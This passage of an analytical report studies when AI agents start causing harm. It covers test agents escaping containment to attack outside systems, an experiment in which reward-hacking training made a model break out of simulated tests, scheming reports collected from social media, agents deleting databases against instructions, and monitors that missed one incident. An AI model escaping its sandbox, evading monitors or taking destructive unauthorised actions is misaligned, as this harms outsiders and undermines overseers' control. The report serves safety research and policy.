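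The length of the runs may also have contributed. Anthropic's seven harmful runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If most of the 141,006 runs were much shorter, the rate among long runs would be higher than 0.004%, and time without human checks would be a better measure of exposure than the number of runs.

Disabled safeguards explain much less of the gap, because the models that caused harm in both sets of tests ran without safeguards, but they do help explain why harm occurred in both. When Anthropic replayed its three original incidents, the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and the filters for autonomous work in its programming tool, Claude Code, would have blocked two.

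The choice of denominator can produce a gap this large even when the harm is the same. By the time of its wider search, Anthropic knew of seven harmful runs instead of six, but the total had grown from 141,006 runs to 481 million transcripts. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,900 without the agents becoming any safer, because the new total included a vast amount of activity in which a break-in was unlikely and counted transcripts, some of which are logs of subordinate agents, instead of whole runs.

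The most useful denominator for estimating the point at which agents begin to cause damage would be the number of runs in which the agent had a live connection, no safeguards and a similar task. Anthropic or AISI could then compare models under the same conditions. The 58% figure for OpenAI is a poor substitute because its agents exchanged messages, so one agent's decision to attack could influence hundreds of others.

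These figures are not failure rates for products, because the testers had told the agents to hack something, which few customers do, and had removed safeguards that customers would have. However, many customers' agents need internet access to do their work, so they lack the isolation that protected outsiders from most test runs. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but measuring how unlikely would require records of ordinary use.

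### The risk levels assigned to the models

If models caused damage only after crossing capability thresholds, the models in these incidents should have crossed them. The table compares the incidents with the companies' cyber levels and with AISI's results on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Where AISI's results do not cover the model itself, the last column gives a related model from the same company.

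| Model in the incident | Company's cyber level | Full-chain completions on AISI's range |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | None | Released version: 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | Earlier Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 |
| Anthropic's research model | None | Earlier Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 |
| OpenAI's two models | Below Critical | Earlier GPT-5.5: 2 or 3 of 10 |

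OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that Astra, the first model the company placed at Critical, took no part in the Hugging Face attack, and that the company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The level of the unreleased model involved in the attack is harder to establish. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each major release, which leaves no obvious occasion to publish a rating for a model that stays inside the company. But the unreleased model cannot have been at Critical if Astra was the first to reach that level.

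OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards for a High model before deployment, but only a Critical model also needs them during development. A High model that OpenAI was still testing could therefore comply with the framework without any of the safeguards it requires for release. The attack on Hugging Face happened at this stage.

Anthropic had no cyber level to assign, either at the time of the January incident or after it revised its policy in February.

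Anterola and colleagues propose a model's first full-chain completion as the trigger, which would have given warning of only one of the two incidents. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the range in April, so a company following the rule would have been warned about three months before the attack on Hugging Face. The January incident happened about three months before any model had completed the range, and the released version of Opus 4.6 later failed all ten of its runs. Ten failures don't rule out some ability, and AISI did not test the early version involved in the incident. Even so, the model caused harm at a level of ability that would have counted as safe under the trigger.

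### Damage below the threshold or a different risk

These cases can be read as evidence that the thresholds were too high. At OpenAI, only the Critical cyber level required safeguards during development, and agents below that level harmed an outside company. If the framework was meant to prevent all unauthorised damage by models under test, the threshold was above the level at which damage began.

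But OpenAI designed Critical for much larger harm. The theft of some private data from one company does not show that a model below Critical could kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither do Anthropic's incidents, in which the worst known effects were stolen credentials, deleted records and unauthorised access to databases.

The other reading is that the thresholds were set for a different risk from the one the incidents exposed. They concern how much damage a model could do if someone used its full ability, whereas the incidents depended on whether the developer could contain the model. Claude broke into its targets through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, without needing the advanced skills that cyber thresholds describe. In 2025, OpenAI treated long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as subjects for research, not as tracked categories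 like cybersecurity. A model could therefore become more likely to evade its limits without moving closer to the Critical threshold.

An experiment at Anthropic supports this reading. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments in which it could get high scores by cheating. They then tested it in simulations, based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, with another language model generating the results of its actions. The trained model showed a tendency to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The training probably changed the model's inclinations far more than its hacking skill, so a capability threshold might have put both versions at the same level.

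However, the two risks overlap. In the Hugging Face case, the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and the skills needed to break into a network can also help an agent break out of a test environment. Poor containment also becomes dangerous only once agents have some minimum ability. Even the simpler attacks required agents that could keep working for many hours, which older models could not do well.

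The second reading explains Anthropic's incidents better, because an open connection let fairly basic attacks succeed. The Hugging Face attack fits both readings, because the agents were skilled enough to break containment but did far less harm than Critical is meant to prevent. A developer could reasonably leave its threshold for catastrophic attacks where it is and add a lower one for containment. To prevent incidents like these, the lower threshold would have to apply before the first test with tools, not before release.

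Deciding where to set that lower threshold is much harder. Anthropic began cyber evaluations in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the earliest incident it has found dates from January 2026. Models may have started causing damage somewhere between those of late 2025 and Opus 4.6, but a change in the test environment could also explain the timing. All four incidents occurred in exercises built by the same partner, and earlier models may never have taken those exercises with an open connection.

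Anthropic could investigate this by running older models in its simulated copies of the incidents. If Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5 almost never attacked outsiders but Opus 4.6 often did, that would be evidence that a new capability or behaviour had appeared. If all three often did, the open connection would be the more important cause. The results so far give no reason to expect harm to increase steadily with newer models, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5. However, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rates in a real environment could be different.

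Anthropic's usual pre-release checks did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested models in an exercise that mixed signs of a real environment with signs of a simulation and offered no permitted solution. Testers choose which situations to include, so a low rate of harm in tests may mean only that they have not yet tried the situations that cause harm.

### Changes in testing and training

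OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access immediately after the attack. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Many workloads involving Astra remained on hold until they met stricter isolation requirements.

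Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. It did not monitor every training run or test that used tools. It now requires such monitoring for both training and evaluation, starting at the level of Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

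OpenAI also checked whether the new system would have caught the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the recorded activity, the system raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the designers already knew what the attack looked like. A better test came on September 20, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and the monitors detected it. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, says OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

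A week after that incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general requirement, that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Safety cases, which are common in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI treats the standard of those industries as a goal it has not yet reached.

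*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI uses to authorise and stop research work. By November, every research job involving agents needed an approved safety case before it could start. Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and if the system itself fails, the models it controls cannot continue. In its November account of safeguards, OpenAI describes combining isolation with training for good behaviour, filters that block actions, and monitoring, so that safety no longer depends on isolation alone.

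ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will have access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run. These assessments could make it possible to calculate the missing failure rates if the evaluators publish how many runs they examined, and under what conditions, along with any failures they find.

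Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of internet access, and later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It introduced a filter that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also found several more configuration errors in its recent internal evaluations. Models had used some of these errors but had not compromised any outside system.

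The company now asks partners to follow several rules when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment should have no internet connection, and partners should verify this before every evaluation. They should tell the agent what it may attack and forbid it to use the internet, rather than only telling it that it has no access. They should also check that each task has a permitted solution, because agents may look elsewhere when their intended target is unavailable. Each rule addresses a condition that contributed to the incidents and applies regardless of the model's score on a capability test.

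### Whether any threshold moved

Neither company lowered an existing capability threshold in response to the incidents. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework but mentioned no change to the definitions of High or Critical. Anthropic changed its tests, training and monitoring without adding a cyber threshold.

OpenAI's monitoring requirement comes closest to changing a threshold, because it applies one important safeguard during development at the level of Sol, which OpenAI rated only High. In effect, OpenAI moved a duty down from Critical to a less capable model without changing how it defines its levels. Observed harm was only part of the reason, since OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face attack and the early results from Astra in its announcement.

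In November, OpenAI proposed that the first shared threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which is much closer to the problem these incidents exposed (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI suggested comparing models using perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations.

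Perplexity alone can't show whether monitoring works. Developers would have to measure how often monitors miss harmful actions by models with different perplexity scores, then choose the highest miss rate they would accept. The 2026 incidents could provide some of the first test cases. When Anthropic replayed incidents through its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, the monitors caught the others but missed the one involving Mythos 5, the most serious alignment failure among them.

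## Usage logs and incident records of deployed agents

Estimating where harm begins in ordinary use, rather than in tests, requires knowing how many customers' agents worked at each level of exposure and how many of those caused harm. Developers' usage logs contain much of the exposure data. Information about harm comes mostly from news stories, security researchers' reports and social media complaints, which several organisations collect in databases.

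### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much independence people give agents built on Claude. Its first source is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not tell which calls belonged to the same job. Its second source is Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. Anthropic could follow whole Claude Code sessions, but nearly all of them involve software work.

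Claude read each API call in context and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it appeared to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. It considers the scores better for comparing actions than as absolute measurements.

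| Group of similar actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking the health of a computer system | 1.1 | 8.0 |

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Some human involvement showed in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex.

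The 0.8% figure applies to single actions, and an agent may take hundreds of them in one job. If a job took 100 actions, and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of jobs would include at least one irreversible action. The true share is probably lower, since irreversible actions are likely concentrated in certain products, such as those that send emails.

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared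 with 5% for new users, which suggests that many of them switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

The study measures exposure to risk but cannot show at what point harm begins, because Anthropic did not record whether any of these actions caused harm. An irreversible action may be an email that the customer wanted to send. A risk score is Claude's judgement of what could go wrong, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls were security tests rather than real work. Even if Anthropic had recorded outcomes, the study would provide little evidence about long runs. The harmful runs in Anthropic's own cyber tests each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, far longer than almost any turn in interactive Claude Code use.

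### Five collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database links public reports of the same event to a single record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes incidents as events that harm individuals and society. The database covers every kind of AI, and its fields for autonomy and for realised or potential harm are optional.

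The OECD's monitor groups news stories about AI incidents and hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. A typical entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes how a programming agent misinterpreted a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage at a company that makes rental software. An AI system wrote the summary, and the page carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

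MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to reclassify the records of the AI Incident Database and score the severity of several types of harm. It adds no cases of its own. MIT classes only 2% of the incidents as having occurred before deployment, so the tracker offers little evidence about failures during testing.

The much smaller Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, according to ITWeb, including deleted databases, break-ins, unauthorised payments and interference with shutdown controls. The same article mentions 53 cases, disclosed by OpenAI alone, in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The two numbers are hard to compare because a database might count all 53 uploads as one incident.

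The Agent Incident Registry, run by the AI security company Enkrypt AI, comes closest to what an onset estimate needs. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) reduced 602 candidate reports to 487 records by merging duplicates. Each record must have a source that the curators have retrieved and an exact quotation from it. They keep leads without such a source in a separate file and do not count them. A second person checked all the records but could see the first person's labels, so the check does not show whether two people would independently classify the cases alike.

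| Collection | What it includes | Verification | Realised harm | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm events in public reports | Editors curate the reports | Optional field | Optional field |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Automated grouping and labelling of news stories | Incident or hazard, with severity | No explicit field |
| MIT tracker | Records of the AI Incident Database | A language model reclassifies them | Severity scores | No explicit field |
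| Vienna database | Incidents involving autonomous agents | No rule given by ITWeb | No rule given by ITWeb | No rule given by ITWeb |
| Agent Incident Registry | Disclosed events that involve an agent's tools or authority, including demonstrations | Retrieved source, exact quotation and second reviewer | Coded | Coded |

### Realised harm by level of autonomy

The Agent Incident Registry counts harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence. One example of realised harm is from July 2025, when an agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data, but this counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

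In 336 of the 487 records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those records (24%) involve realised harm. The share rises with autonomy:

| Level of autonomy | Share of records with realised harm |
|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% |
| Copilot that needs approval for its actions | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 54% |

The percentages are shares of published records, not of agents or runs, and the mix of records changes with autonomy. Kumar and colleagues therefore reject interpreting them as a dose–response curve, with an apparent onset between copilots and semi-autonomous agents.

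The mix of record types can have a large effect on the share showing realised harm. Across the whole registry, 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and spontaneous failures involve realised harm (89%), compared with 5 of the 285 records of reported vulnerabilities and research demonstrations (2%). If these rates were the same at every level of autonomy, a group with 7% of its records from real events would show about 8% realised harm, and a group with 60% would show about 54%. These match the lowest and highest figures in the table, even though the calculation assumes that autonomy has no effect on either rate.

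Real events may be more common among fully autonomous agents because autonomy makes agents more dangerous, or because researchers have tested copilots more often. The habits of individual publishers also strongly affect the figures. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Leaving it out raises the overall share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* states that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

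### Incidents that users posted on X

Databases that depend on the news tend to miss technical failures that interest only programmers. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for such failures in screenshots and conversations shared on the social network X. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the user or developer. The study also counted related behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

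The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the strength of the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents. In a check on 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts' scores agreed with each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored only 5, which means the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the report was not fully credible.

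Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so growing discussion of the subject does not explain the whole increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that agents may have become more inclined to misbehave, but that people may also have used them more or posted better evidence. They found that the AI Incident Database included only a small fraction of these cases.

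Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, with a few exceptions. Claude Code deleted the servers and databases behind a service that held two and a half years of students' work. Google's programming agent Antigravity, asked to clear a cache, erased a user's entire drive. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund gave about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for far less. In Anthropic's study, cryptocurrency trading had an average risk score of only 2.2, which shows why such scores need checking against actual losses.

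Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that these more severe harms may reflect poor capability instead of scheming. The agents may have misunderstood their instructions or failed to foresee the consequences of their actions. If so, a more capable model with the same access might cause fewer such accidents, and a threshold that tightened as capability rose would restrict the wrong models most. This is another reason to fit separate curves for accidents and misuse.

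The accidents also suggest that time without human checks is a poor exposure variable for some kinds of damage. The PocketOS agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, and Antigravity erased the drive with one command. Even a check every minute could have come too late. A better variable for such damage might be the number of destructive commands an agent can run without approval.

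### Incidents that companies disclose

Companies that provide or use AI systems should be well placed to record the harm those systems cause, but they rarely report it to the public. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC, into a list of 9,001 incidents involving all kinds of AI, and compared them with the risks that companies described in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filings from both before and after the event. The company never disclosed the relevant type of risk in half of these cases, and it reported the incident itself in only 33 (1.7%).

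In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta added AI agents to the risks in its filings without acknowledging that this risk had already led to an incident. The omission may be legal, since companies have to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor, and one incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company of Meta's size.

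Disclosure also followed attention to AI more closely than it followed harm. The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and 27% came in the first three months of 2024. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of the same type at the same company. An analyst who treated new disclosures as a sign of new harm would conclude that the harm began suddenly in early 2024, when the main change was in what companies chose to disclose.

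It is also hard to tell from the databases which model caused the first harm. Only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents have a known starting date. Where both dates are known, the database's date is a median of 117 days later, and the developer may have released a new model in between. For deliberate misuse, 1,706 of the 3,828 incident records name no provider or user organisation.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

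Developers sometimes publish reports on customers who misuse their models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a cyber espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page records the allegation that the group got around Claude Code's safeguards and used it to automate 80–90% of the work.

If the account is right, agents were doing most of the work in a real attack by November 2025, about five months before any model completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The first-completion trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose would therefore have given no warning. The real attack could come first because people did the rest of the work, whereas AISI requires the agent to finish alone.

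However, the case does not show when damage onset occurred in cyber. Onset requires harm above background, and state-backed groups were breaking into organisations long before they had AI agents. The 80–90% figure describes how the group divided its work, not how much more damage it did. If the group would have attacked the same targets by hand with the same success, the agents saved it labour but added no harm to outsiders. If automation let it attack ten times as many targets, the added harm could be large. To estimate the added harm with the expected-harm model, an investigator would need to know how the agents changed the number of attempts, their success rate or the harm per success.

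The date also depends on who was monitoring, and earlier campaigns could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic can monitor accounts on its own servers, but no developer can monitor an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. Anthropic has since described more cases, and ITWeb mentions a Russian operation in which agents rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it. Such reports show that attackers are using agents in more ways, but calculating a rate would require the number of accounts Anthropic examined and an estimate of how many attackers it missed.

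### How reporting and growing use distort an onset estimate

The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × probability of harm per use × share of harmful uses that people report

A rise in reports could come from any of them. In the invented example below, people use agents four times as much in the second year, so reports double even though the rate of harm per session halves. The last column shows the same use and harm as the second year, but with more victims coming forward.

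| | First year | Second year | Second year with more reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 1 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful sessions per 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful sessions | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Share reported | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 | 100 |

With more reporting, reports rise fivefold even though each session becomes half as dangerous. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found about the same increase on X. Their data cannot show how the rate of incidents per use changed, but use was growing fast. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and a later Anthropic study found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. If use of agents had doubled over the study period and users had become about two and a half times as likely to post a convincing screenshot, reported incidents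 would have risen 4.9-fold with no change in the risk per use.

The same problem affects longer series. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 149 AI incidents in 2023 and 362 in 2025. The paper calls these counts severe underestimates, which is plausible, but underreporting distorts the trend only if the share of incidents reported changes. If that share stayed constant and use grew more than 2.4-fold in those two years, harm per use fell.

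Even constant underreporting affects the estimated onset. In the invented example of a company that lets an agent maintain its servers, the onset for changes outside the task was one hour, with a threshold of one run per thousand above background. If staff had reported only a tenth of the changes, the apparent excess over background would have been 0.4 runs per thousand at one hour instead of 4, and 2.8 at eight hours instead of 28. The estimated onset would have moved from one hour to eight, and a regulator who relied on it would have set the limit much too high.

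Severe harm may be more likely to come to light than small unauthorised changes, but even that is uncertain. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which relies mostly on public reports, cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

Incident records without usage totals can also hide the exposure levels at which agents are most dangerous. In early January 2026, about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. If those turns were 20 times as likely to cause harm as shorter ones, they would still account for only about 2% of harmful turns. Someone who saw only a list of incidents, even a complete one, might conclude that long turns were the safest.

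### Data that would link exposure to harm

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) expect incidents to increase as more people use agents, and want structured information about those incidents. Estimating the onset of harm also requires the same information about harmless sessions. For each session, an investigator would want to know the model version, the agent's access and permissions, the time between human checks, the active safeguards, and whether harm followed. For harmful sessions, the record should also include the size of the loss, when it began, and when somebody noticed it.

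The developer of an agent has logs of what it did, while the customer knows whether a deleted file mattered and whether an employee reviewed the result. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably group separate API requests into sessions. If customers' software attached a session number to every request, a customer who later discovered a loss could give the developer that number, and the developer could find the relevant actions without reading other customers' data.

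An investigator would need detailed records of only a random sample of harmless sessions to compare with the harmful ones. Epidemiologists often study rare diseases this way, comparing people who have the disease with a random sample of people who don't. Suppose 60 of 100 harmful sessions had run without manual approval, compared with 300 of 1,000 randomly chosen harmless ones. The odds of harm would be 3.5 times as high without approval, since (60/40) ÷ (300/700) = 3.5. If the developer also had a total session count, say 10 million, the investigator could estimate the rates of harm as about one in 50,000 sessions without approval and one in 175,000 with it.

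That comparison would be misleading if experienced users skipped approval more often and also gave their agents harder tasks, so the investigator should compare sessions with similar tasks. It would also be misleading if one group reported harm more readily than the other. To reduce this problem, a fixed group of customers could agree to check a random sample of their sessions for damage, whether or not anyone had complained, and to use the same definition of harm every year.

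Regulators could require providers to report some of these data. The EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. If providers also had to report how many sessions they ran at each level of access and autonomy, the authorities could calculate incident rates and publish them without naming customers.

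## Inference when serious harm is rare

Even complete records of agents' sessions would contain few serious losses, because most sessions do no damage. An investigator may therefore have to judge how dangerous an agent is from a long series of harmless sessions. Such a series can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, especially if the sessions are similar.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent causes serious harm in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent of one another. The probability that n runs in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with n harmless runs is the one that would produce them only 5% of the time:

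(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a thousand harmless runs put the rate of harm below about three in 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million harmless runs.

If one run causes serious harm, the developer needs about 4.7 million runs in total to support the same claim. Even an agent with a true rate of one in ten million, a tenth of the maximum allowed, has about a 26% chance of causing serious harm at least once in three million runs.

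AISI reported a cost of $85 per run for its 32-step attack on a simulated network. At that rate, three million runs would cost $255 million. Simple tasks cost far less, and a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. But the developer also has to detect the harm. If its monitors miss half of the harmful runs, it needs six million runs with no detected harm instead of three million.

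### Ultra-reliable software and driverless cars

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the same problem in software whose failure could crash an aircraft, for which a typical limit is one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this limit would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by running several separately written programs and letting them vote. If three programs each failed once in 1,000 hours, and their failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But experiments had shown that programs by different programmers tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could justify assuming independence. Copies of one language model have even more in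 common than separately written programs.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that a program's failure-free record alone supports only modest claims about its future reliability. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an engineer has no other reason to trust it, it has only about a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied similar statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths,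 which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* mentions a death in federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026, when a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car and fell into the path of another vehicle. Even if that were the only death over the whole distance, the 95% upper limit on the death rate, counting deaths regardless of fault, would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

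The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. The table shows crashes per million miles, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exact.

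Waymo calculated these figures itself. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), critics object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. But an independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, supports the general result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies do not publish their mileage. Researchers also had to read each crash report to decide whether a person would have reported the crash, which the study, *Rise of the machines*, calls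 unsustainable as fleets grow.

Driverless cars show what observation can realistically achieve. Tens of millions of miles were enough to measure common injuries, but hundreds of millions have not been enough to establish the death rate. Waymo also has an advantage over most AI developers because miles are a natural unit of exposure and police records show how often human drivers cause the same harm.

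### Why agents are not independent trials

The rule of three does not hold for runs that share a task or exchange messages, because their outcomes are correlated, like those of animals from the same litter. The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate of the average rate:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of m independent outcomes, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/m. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

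The table applies the formula to 1,200 runs with a correlation of 0.1.

| Grouping of the 1,200 runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| All unrelated | 1,200 |
| 120 groups of 10 | 632 |
| 12 groups of 100 | 110 |
| One group of 1,200 | 10 |

The last row resembles the Hugging Face attack, in which some 1,200 agents could influence one another through messages, though nobody has measured their correlation. Adding agents to a single group adds little information. With a correlation of 0.1, even a million agents would provide only as much information as ten independent agents.

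The formula is only a rough guide when no harm has occurred. If 1,200 harmless runs are independent, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.25%. Treating them as ten independent runs gives a limit of 26%. The beta-binomial, a common statistical model for grouped events, gives about 7% with the same correlation. The right limit depends on how failures cluster, which cannot be estimated from a record without failures.

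Developers can reduce the correlation by testing many different tasks instead of repeating a few. They cannot remove it completely, because every copy has the same model weights. Suppose a model has a flaw that appears only when a software library returns an error message introduced in an update. Three million harmless runs before the update would not reveal the flaw, and every agent using the library could fail on the day of the update.

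### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three ignores everything the investigator knew before the test. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible rate of harm. Few people could justify a prior that detailed, and a carelessly chosen one can make a system look safer than it is.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only part of her prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some engineering goal. Among all the prior distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies a version of this method to driverless cars.

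Suppose the goal is one harmful run in ten million, and the developer wants to claim a rate of at most one in a million. The most pessimistic prior places the assessor's 90% exactly at one in ten million. It places the other 10% just above one in a million, the lowest rate at which the claim is false and therefore the hardest to rule out. After n harmless runs, confidence in the claim is:

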